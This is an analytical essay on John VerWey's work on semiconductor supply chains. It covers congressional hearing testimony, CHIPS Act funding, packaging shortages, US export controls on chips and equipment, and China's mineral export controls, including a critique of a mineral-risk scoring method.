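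Commissioner Robin Cleveland asked why VerWey was raising an alarm when China's share had fallen in almost every category except batteries. He replied that the decline was partly a result of how broad the categories were, and that some companies had probably moved production to countries near China. The same problem affects the 5 percent figure for semiconductors, because a chip that arrives inside a Chinese laptop counts as part of a computer. The method also leaves out American production, so a high share of imports need not mean a high share of what the country uses. Trade data are an easy first check for a government that cannot yet do the full mapping.

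### A target of three suppliers

For every stage of a critical supply chain, VerWey proposed a goal of at least three manufacturers in the United States or friendly countries that can together meet 50 percent of current and forecast American demand. He called the numbers "notional" in a footnote and took them from an Energy Department report on the electric grid, not from an analysis of chips.

Silicon wafers easily pass the test. Jan-Peter Kleinhans, a semiconductor analyst at the Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, told the same hearing that five companies controlled around 90 percent of the world market. Two are Japanese, and the others are from Taiwan, Germany and South Korea. Even without the Taiwanese company, four suppliers in friendly countries would remain, with enough capacity to meet far more than half of American demand.

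But the two Japanese companies together hold more than half the market, so a disaster in Japan could still leave fabs everywhere competing for the rest. VerWey's list of risk factors includes whether one country has more than half of world capacity, but his target does not. The target also doesn't cover whether friendly suppliers have spare output or have already promised it to other customers, and a country that only just met it could lose half its supply. It does catch the most obvious problem, however. Build-up film fails the target because one company dominates the market, even though that company is in a friendly country.

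### Disagreements at the hearing

Commissioner Derek Scissors told VerWey that his testimony went in too many directions and asked him to choose one measure. VerWey chose a leading-edge fab, because "fabs exert gravitational pull on their suppliers" and bring skilled jobs with them. Scissors said he would rather control the materials, since whoever controlled them would have "a chokehold over your fab". VerWey answered that mines need a lot of patient capital and often fail, while companies such as Apple were already asking for more chips.

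*Betting the House*, a later paper, gives Scissors's objection more weight. VerWey still expected fabs to attract suppliers, but he no longer thought this would be enough. TSMC's list of 100 foreign materials supports this shift in emphasis. A chemical company may follow a large customer to Arizona, but krypton is a by-product of steelmaking, and a fab's demand for it will not create a local steel industry.

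Kleinhans agreed with VerWey that governments needed permanent teams to map supply chains, but disagreed about how much they could reshore. He thought large-scale reshoring of packaging to the United States would probably not be economically viable, because packaging is less profitable and needs more labour than fabrication. He favoured moving some packaging to allied countries, mainly because a hostile government can tamper with a chip more easily during packaging than during fabrication. He expected this to improve global resilience only to a limited extent, since packaging was less geographically concentrated than cutting-edge fabrication.

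He also argued that governments were pushing chipmakers to build factories without asking whether carmakers, phone companies and cloud providers would pay more for the chips. If they would not, a subsidised fab might stand partly idle while they ordered from Taiwan. VerWey agreed and said the discussion now had to turn to who would buy the chips. Commissioner Aaron Friedberg suggested that the different aims did not conflict, but that pursuing them together would cost more. Kleinhans replied that a government can spend each tax dollar only once.

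VerWey included allies and Mexico in his plan because packaging in the United States would be expensive. Deciding what should come first is harder. CSET's *Recommendations to the U.S. Department of Commerce*, from his own think tank, advised making leading-edge logic chips the top priority for manufacturing subsidies. AEI's *Does the CHIPS and Science Act Argue for Industrial Policy*, however, takes a position close to VerWey's, arguing that such spending is less likely to be worthwhile unless it supports a full American supply chain.

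### Capacity and shortages in 2025 and 2026

The Commerce Department mostly prioritized fabs. By January 2025 it had awarded 19 companies up to $36.2 billion in grants and loans. About $2.2 billion of that, or 6 percent, went to the main packaging and materials suppliers, according to figures from the Congressional Research Service. The true share could be higher, because large chipmakers may spend part of their own awards on packaging.

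| Company | Main product of the US project | Maximum grants and loans |
|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | Packaged high-bandwidth memory | $958 million |
| Amkor | Packaging and testing | $407 million |
| GlobalWafers | Silicon wafers | $406 million |
| Hemlock Semiconductor | Purified silicon | $325 million |
| Entegris | Filters and containers for pure chemicals | $77 million |
| Absolics | Glass substrates | $75 million |

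Another 12 companies had preliminary agreements but no final award as of June 2026. They included Sumika, a Japanese-owned chemical supplier that had been expected to receive $52 million.

Little of the new capacity has reached the market. In August 2026, four years after the CHIPS Act became law, Electronics360 put the American share of advanced packaging at 3 percent and reported that chips from US fabs still had to go to Taiwan for it, as in VerWey's Arizona example. VerWey's own 3 percent figure covered all ATP, so the two figures can't be used to show a trend.

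Amkor's plant could shorten it. TrendForce's *TSMC, Amkor Sign 10-Year Arizona Advanced Packaging Pact* (2026) reported that TSMC agreed in June 2026 to buy advanced packaging and testing from Amkor in Arizona for ten years. This is the kind of customer demand that Kleinhans had called for. Amkor's federal award is only about 3 percent of the $12 billion it now plans to spend, which suggests that AI orders have done more than subsidies to make packaging in America profitable. The company has delayed its planned start of production from 2027 to 2028, after changing sites within Peoria. Residents near the first site had worried about industrial chemicals in their water.

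The industry did run short of packaging capacity, though perhaps not in the way VerWey forecast. Liu (2026) reported in the Taiwanese trade paper Digitimes that packaging and testing were chip designers' most pressing bottleneck in June 2026, and also mentioned tight supplies of related materials (*IC design firms race to secure packaging capacity*). Nvidia and its competitors were still short of TSMC's advanced packaging in early July (Chen, 2026, *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain*), and packaging companies were raising prices by the end of the month (Chen, 2026, *AI strains mature-node and packaging capacity*).

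These reports support VerWey's broader warning that packaging could hold back chip supply, but they do not confirm his gap of 40 million square feet of substrate space in 2025. The Machine Behind AI's *Advanced Packaging*, an online chapter with no named author, reports that Morgan Stanley forecast in April 2026 that substrates might be a problem in 2026 and 2027. If that account is right, analysts were still expecting the substrate shortage a year after VerWey's date for it. The immediate cause of the packaging shortage also differed from the dangers he had stressed. No government cut off supplies, and AI companies ordered more than TSMC could package.

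## Export controls by the United States and by China

In 2021 the U.S. Commerce Department was considering limits on sales of "foundational technologies" to China, a category that Congress created in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 for technologies essential to national security. VerWey read the chip industry's public comments and gave his own view in *Foundational Technology Export Controls & Microelectronics*, a post in his newsletter, Semi-Literate. He wanted strict controls on the equipment and software that China needed to make the most advanced chips, and none on ordinary commercial chips.

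### The case for narrow controls

VerWey began by describing how much the American and Chinese chip industries depended on each other. China was building its own industry with American design software and chipmaking equipment, and it had become the US chip industry's largest and fastest-growing export market. In five years, China's share of world spending on chipmaking equipment had risen from 5 percent to over 25 percent. VerWey wrote that China was "basically funding the US chip industry's innovation budget", because American suppliers put part of their profit from these sales into research, which helped them stay ahead of the Chinese companies that hoped to replace them.

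A broad ban would seriously damage China's plans in the short term, but American firms would lose revenue and have less to spend on research. Foreign competitors would take some of the sales, and China would try harder to make its own substitutes.

Thirteen companies and trade associations had made much the same argument, in more than 275 pages of comments. VerWey listed how much some of them depended on China:

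| Company | Main business | China's share of sales |
|---|---|---|
| Marvell | Chip design | 40% |
| Applied Materials | Chipmaking equipment | 29% |
| Intel | Chip design and production | 27% |
| Teradyne | Test equipment | 22% |
| Lam Research | Chipmaking equipment | 16% |
| KLA | Inspection equipment | 16% |
| ASML | Lithography machines | 15% |
| Cadence | Design software | 10% |

These companies had an obvious interest in the outcome. Cadence warned that a ban might help Chinese design software companies overtake American ones, which VerWey called "hyperbolic, yet cautionary". Cadence spent 40 percent of its revenue of about $2 billion on research. Losing every Chinese customer would cost it about $200 million a year in sales. If it still spent 40 percent of revenue on research, its research budget would fall by about $80 million, or one tenth.

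A ban on exports of chip design software looked attractive because American firms had 96 percent of the world market, but Chinese firms were already working on alternatives, and customers in China could copy software they had already licensed. About 1,500 engineers in China worked on design software, only 300 of them for Chinese companies. A ban might leave the other 1,200 looking for work with a Chinese competitor.

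VerWey's own proposal had five parts:

- leave American commercial chips alone, and avoid targeting individual Chinese companies without good reason;
- restrict all equipment and design software that China needs for chips below 16/14 nanometres, a generation of manufacturing technology that was already several years old;
- keep selling software for packaging and circuit boards, which China can get elsewhere;
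- persuade Japan and the Netherlands to adopt the same controls, so that their companies do not take the lost sales;
- use CHIPS Act money to support research at companies that can show they lost sales.

VerWey cited an estimate that the equipment controls would have cost American, Japanese and Dutch suppliers a combined $920 million in 2021, and said that offsetting this would be "nothing". That was too optimistic, because the estimate covers only one year and leaves out design software, while the losses would recur and probably grow with the Chinese market. The CHIPS Act, which Congress funded in 2022, does not compensate companies for lost exports.

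### China's plans and earlier controls

VerWey thought export controls could slow China's chip industry but that there was "no stopping" it. His 2019 trade commission papers help explain why. He wrote that by 1985 Chinese state factories had imported 24 second-hand production lines, and only one factory met its targets. In the 1990s, a joint venture with the American company Lucent took eight years to start and made outdated chips. Another, with Japan's NEC, started on time, but NEC copied the layout of an existing plant and staffed the new one mainly with Japanese engineers, so the Chinese side learned little.

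The state tried again in 2014 with a national investment fund for chips. The finance ministry was the largest shareholder, and China Tobacco held 11 percent. VerWey describes the fund as endowed with $150 billion, but judging by his later figures, this was probably a target for national and local funds together. By 2017 the national fund had secured about $21 billion and local funds had raised more than $80 billion.

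Some of this money went into buying foreign companies. Before 2014, Chinese companies had bought only six US chip companies, in deals worth $214 million in total. By 2016 they had announced deals for 34, and the completed ones were worth $8.1 billion. The US government blocked several later bids and, in 2018, tightened its screening of foreign investment. Chinese companies could still buy American equipment and software after that, so the foundational technology rules mattered a great deal.

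China was also short of skilled people. VerWey cited a forecast that its chip industry, which had about 300,000 workers, would need 700,000 by 2020. SMIC, the largest Chinese foundry, was five to six years behind the leading edge and had about a tenth of TSMC's capacity on the largest wafers. In the paper's abstract, VerWey predicted that China's plans would fall short, but in the conclusion he expected the industry to catch up "eventually". Both predictions could be right if China misses its 2030 deadline and catches up later.

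According to VerWey, earlier US controls had done little to slow China. American officials tried to keep China two generations behind, but European and Japanese companies could sell much of what the United States restricted. In the late 1990s, the Chinese chipmaker Huahong turned down IBM and Rockwell as partners because it feared they would not get export licences. It chose NEC instead, so the United States lost the business and China still got its factory. This experience supports VerWey's later insistence on working with allies.

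A ban could still be powerful when China had no alternative supplier. In April 2018 the Commerce Department barred American companies from dealing with the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE, and the ban nearly destroyed ZTE. The department lifted it in July, but Alibaba and other Chinese companies reportedly sped up their investment in domestic chips. This is some of VerWey's best evidence that controls encourage substitutes. But China's big spending programme was already four years old, so controls cannot explain all of its effort.

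VerWey also discussed this history on the ChinaTalk podcast episode *China's Chip Dreams*, where Schneider interviewed him about state investment funds, export controls and "Fabs not Labs". The slogan reverses the title of another episode, *Labs over Fabs* (Schneider, 2021), in which Schneider and the historian Chris Miller argued for spending chip subsidies more broadly than Congress then planned. "Fabs not Labs" is close to VerWey's position at the 2022 hearing, where he chose a leading-edge fab as his top priority.

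### US controls since 2022

The Biden administration restricted AI chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022 and expanded the rules in October 2023 and December 2024, according to ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*. The equipment rules were close to what VerWey had proposed. They also set the limit for processors and other logic chips at 16/14 nanometres, and Japan and the Netherlands later adopted coordinated controls. The AI chip restrictions went against his advice because Nvidia's processors were American commercial products.

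Chip controls limit China's compute sooner than equipment controls do, but they also take time to work. DeepSeek reportedly trained its May 2024 model on Nvidia A100 chips it had stockpiled before the October 2022 rules, according to CSIS (2025). The United States did not restrict the H800, which DeepSeek used for its better-known R1 model, until October 2023. Equipment controls take longer because Chinese fabs can keep using the machines they already have.

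VerWey has published little about AI chips specifically. In 2019 he wrote that China recognised that hardware was important for training AI and was investing in supercomputers. He also pointed out that Hikvision, a Chinese maker of facial recognition cameras, depended on Intel and Nvidia. His 2022 article on AI hardware was mainly about the risk of relying on TSMC.

VerWey's 2021 post discussed a proposal from Microsoft and OpenAI to build controls into the technology, using software features and tamper-resistant hardware. He called it the most creative idea for reforming export controls, but doubted that BIS had the technical skill to carry it out. He takes no position in these works on the 2022 U.S. limits on China's compute.

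Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the State Department and the National Security Council, is more confident about controls on chips. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, he argued that the controls showed signs of working and that Huawei could not catch up with Nvidia. He rejected Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's claim that China was "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking. If McGuire is right, how long China's shortage of AI chips lasts will depend largely on its access to equipment.

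The equipment controls have a weaker record. *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo*, from ChinaTalk, praised the October 2022 rules but concluded that controls were not slowing China's progress in advanced chips as intended. Congressional testimony in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Export Control Loopholes* blamed gaps in the equipment rules. The witness said the United States had tried to deny China advanced AI chips but had not fully cut off "the machines that make the machines".

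Other evidence supports VerWey's warning about substitutes. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Congress that China was racing to make its own photoresist, etching tools, design software, memory and even advanced lithography machines. Coalition for Prosperous America's *In Hearing, Congress Says China Stealing American AI Models* reported that he still thought controls had "bought us some time", and that large Chinese technology companies were struggling to get chips.

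Chip controls can strengthen Chinese substitutes if controls on chipmaking equipment are weak. VerWey wrote in 2019 that China's state-owned chipmakers often made products that few customers wanted. A Chinese AI company that cannot buy from Nvidia has more reason to buy from Huawei, and Huawei's manufacturers can use the extra business to improve. VerWey's plan would have kept China buying American chips while making it harder for China to produce its own, but it would not have directly limited China's compute in the meantime.

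The choice depends partly on how soon AI will matter for national security, a question ICLE treats as central to the debate. If the next few years are decisive, restricting chips now justifies losing more sales. VerWey's plan makes more sense if the main danger is a strong Chinese chip industry in ten years.

### Foreign-owned fabs and the 2026 change

In August 2025 BIS moved to end licence-free exports of American equipment to foreign-owned fabs in China. VerWey calculated in 2019 that majority foreign-owned fabs accounted for 47 percent of China's capacity on the largest wafers, and that Intel, Samsung and SK Hynix made most of the memory chips produced in China. Much of the cost of stricter licensing could therefore fall on companies from allied countries and their American suppliers.

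A licence requirement can act like a ban if officials do not process the applications. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* reported in September 2025 that approvals had nearly stopped and tens of thousands of applications were waiting. Current and former officials said export controls had become less important to the Commerce Department than trade talks, and many specialists had left. VerWey had complained in 2021 that the system badly needed reform and that few people outside the industry cared.

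The Trump administration then relaxed the controls on some AI chips through a rule that JD Supra's *A Mixed Bag of Chips* dates to 14 January 2026. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), BIS agreed to consider licence applications case by case for chips below certain performance limits, if the same models were already on sale in the United States. The White House also announced a 25 percent tariff on imports of chips in the same performance range, with exceptions for uses such as American data centres.

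Willkie's *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026) describes this policy as an attempt to keep the US lead in compute while letting American companies win more customers in China. The policy is closer to VerWey's 2021 position than the earlier rules were. But VerWey wanted the government to compensate companies for lost sales, whereas JD Supra lists profiting from sales to China among the government's aims. BIS has changed its rules on AI chips almost every year since 2022, so these terms may have changed by December 2026.

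### China's own export controls

VerWey's 2021 post omitted one possible downside of US controls, which is that China might withhold exports of its own in response. Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that the two countries now apply controls from opposite ends of the supply chain. The United States restricts advanced technology, and China restricts the minerals that manufacturers need to make it.

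VerWey and three colleagues at his laboratory studied China's system in NBR's *Charting China's Export Controls* (2025). China's Export Control Law of 2020 allows the country to retaliate against others that "abuse" their own controls. In 2024 China also claimed authority over some goods made abroad with Chinese technology, much as the United States does under its foreign direct product rule.

In 2023, China began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in specialised chips. It had about 98 percent of the world's production capacity for gallium and 60 percent for germanium. Exports jumped before the rules took effect, then fell sharply and largely recovered. But as of September 2024, there were no recorded shipments of either metal to the United States or the Netherlands that year. In December 2024, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the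 United States.

The effect on American companies is hard to see in ordinary trade data. The United States imports most of its gallium in finished wafers, mainly from Germany and Japan. In 2022 only about 6 percent of its gallium arsenide wafers came directly from China. But the German and Japanese producers rely on Chinese gallium, and China could grant them licences on condition that they do not supply American customers.

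New production will take time and could easily fail. A zinc smelter in Tennessee planned a $150 million plant that would recover about 40 tons of gallium and 30 tons of germanium a year, starting roughly two years after it secured the money. Chinese producers could respond by flooding the market and driving down the price. Volatile prices helped close gallium operations in Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan between 2013 and 2016.

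China's export controls can also hurt Chinese companies. China banned exports of certain technology for making rare earth magnets, although Japanese firms had comparable technology. The ban threatened a Chinese magnet company's plan for a $100 million plant in Mexico and gave foreign competitors a chance to win its customers. In 2021, VerWey had warned American officials about the same kind of damage.

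### Predicting the next mineral

The authors scored 16 minerals to estimate which ones China might restrict next. Each score has four parts:

- **Dominance** adds up to 5 points for China's share of world extraction or production.
- **Export dependence** subtracts up to 5 points if Chinese producers sell much of their output abroad, because a ban would hurt them more.
- **US priority** adds 3 points for each of two government lists of strategic materials that include the mineral, and up to 5 for federal investment.
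- **Chokepoint** adds up to 5 points when a few countries dominate supply and China has a large share.

To measure how concentrated supply is, they used the Herfindahl-Hirschman index:

$$H = \sum_i s_i^2$$

where *s* is each supplier's share of the market. If three countries supply 50, 30 and 20 percent, the index is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. A mineral gets the full 5 points if the index is at least 0.25 and China's share is above 33 percent.

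| Mineral | Dominance | Export dependence | US priority | Chokepoint | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphite | 5 | −1 | 8 | 5 | 17 |
| Manganese | 3 | 0 | 9 | 5 | 17 |
| Rare earths | 5 | −1 | 8 | 5 | 17 |
| Cobalt | 3 | 0 | 9 | 3 | 15 |
| Germanium | 3 | −1 | 11 | 1 | 14 |
| Tungsten | 5 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 14 |
| Antimony | 3 | −1 | 7 | 3 | 12 |
| Lithium | 5 | −5 | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| Gallium | 3 | −1 | 6 | 1 | 9 |

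According to the paper, a draft had identified antimony as a top potential target before China restricted it in August 2024. This is weak support for the method, because antimony was eighth in the published ranking and half of the minerals scored at least as high. China had already restricted graphite, germanium and some rare earth technologies by then, so their high scores were not predictions.

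Gallium is a bigger problem, because China restricted it in the first round and it still ranked near the bottom. This seems to be partly due to a scoring mistake, since a 98 percent share should earn 5 points for dominance but gallium got 3. Correcting this would raise its total to 11, which is only enough to tie for tenth place. Its low chokepoint score probably reflects the small share of imports that come directly from China. VerWey's 2022 measure of import dependence had the same weakness.

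The paper acknowledges that its method is "not statistically rigorous" and offers it as a first check. It does not test whether other weights would have worked better. US priorities can contribute as many as 11 points to a mineral's score, more than twice the maximum for China's dominance of production, so a mineral can score highly mainly because the US government is spending money on it.

### China's restrictions in 2025 and 2026

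China's 2025 restrictions were a better test of the method. In February China restricted tungsten, which had scored 14, along with tellurium, bismuth, molybdenum and indium, which had not been scored. In April it restricted seven rare earth elements, which fits the top score for that group. The ranking worked fairly well for the 16 minerals it covered, but it covered too few.

Powell's *China's Material Squeeze Exposes U.S. Industrial Fragility* describes another round in October, which covered lithium batteries, graphite anode materials and rare earth technologies. Graphite and rare earths had also scored highly in the ranking. Lithium had scored lower because Chinese producers depended heavily on exports, but the ranking covered only minerals, and China restricted finished batteries. VerWey's earlier work was more useful here than the ranking, because he had shown in 2022 that American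 dependence on Chinese lithium-ion batteries was growing.

The scores also don't predict when China will impose a control or what would make it stop. In November 2025 China suspended the October round for a year as part of a trade truce. USCC's *Chained to China* (2025) found that Beijing had used mineral controls to seek concessions in trade talks with the United States, so the timing may depend as much on those talks as on the minerals. CSIS's *The Hidden Risk of Rising U.S.-PRC Tensions* recommended that the Commerce Department lead a study of US vulnerabilities to Chinese retaliation and use it to judge the risks of future US controls. The ranking could help officials decide which minerals to examine first, but they would also need to trace Chinese materials through the countries that process them.
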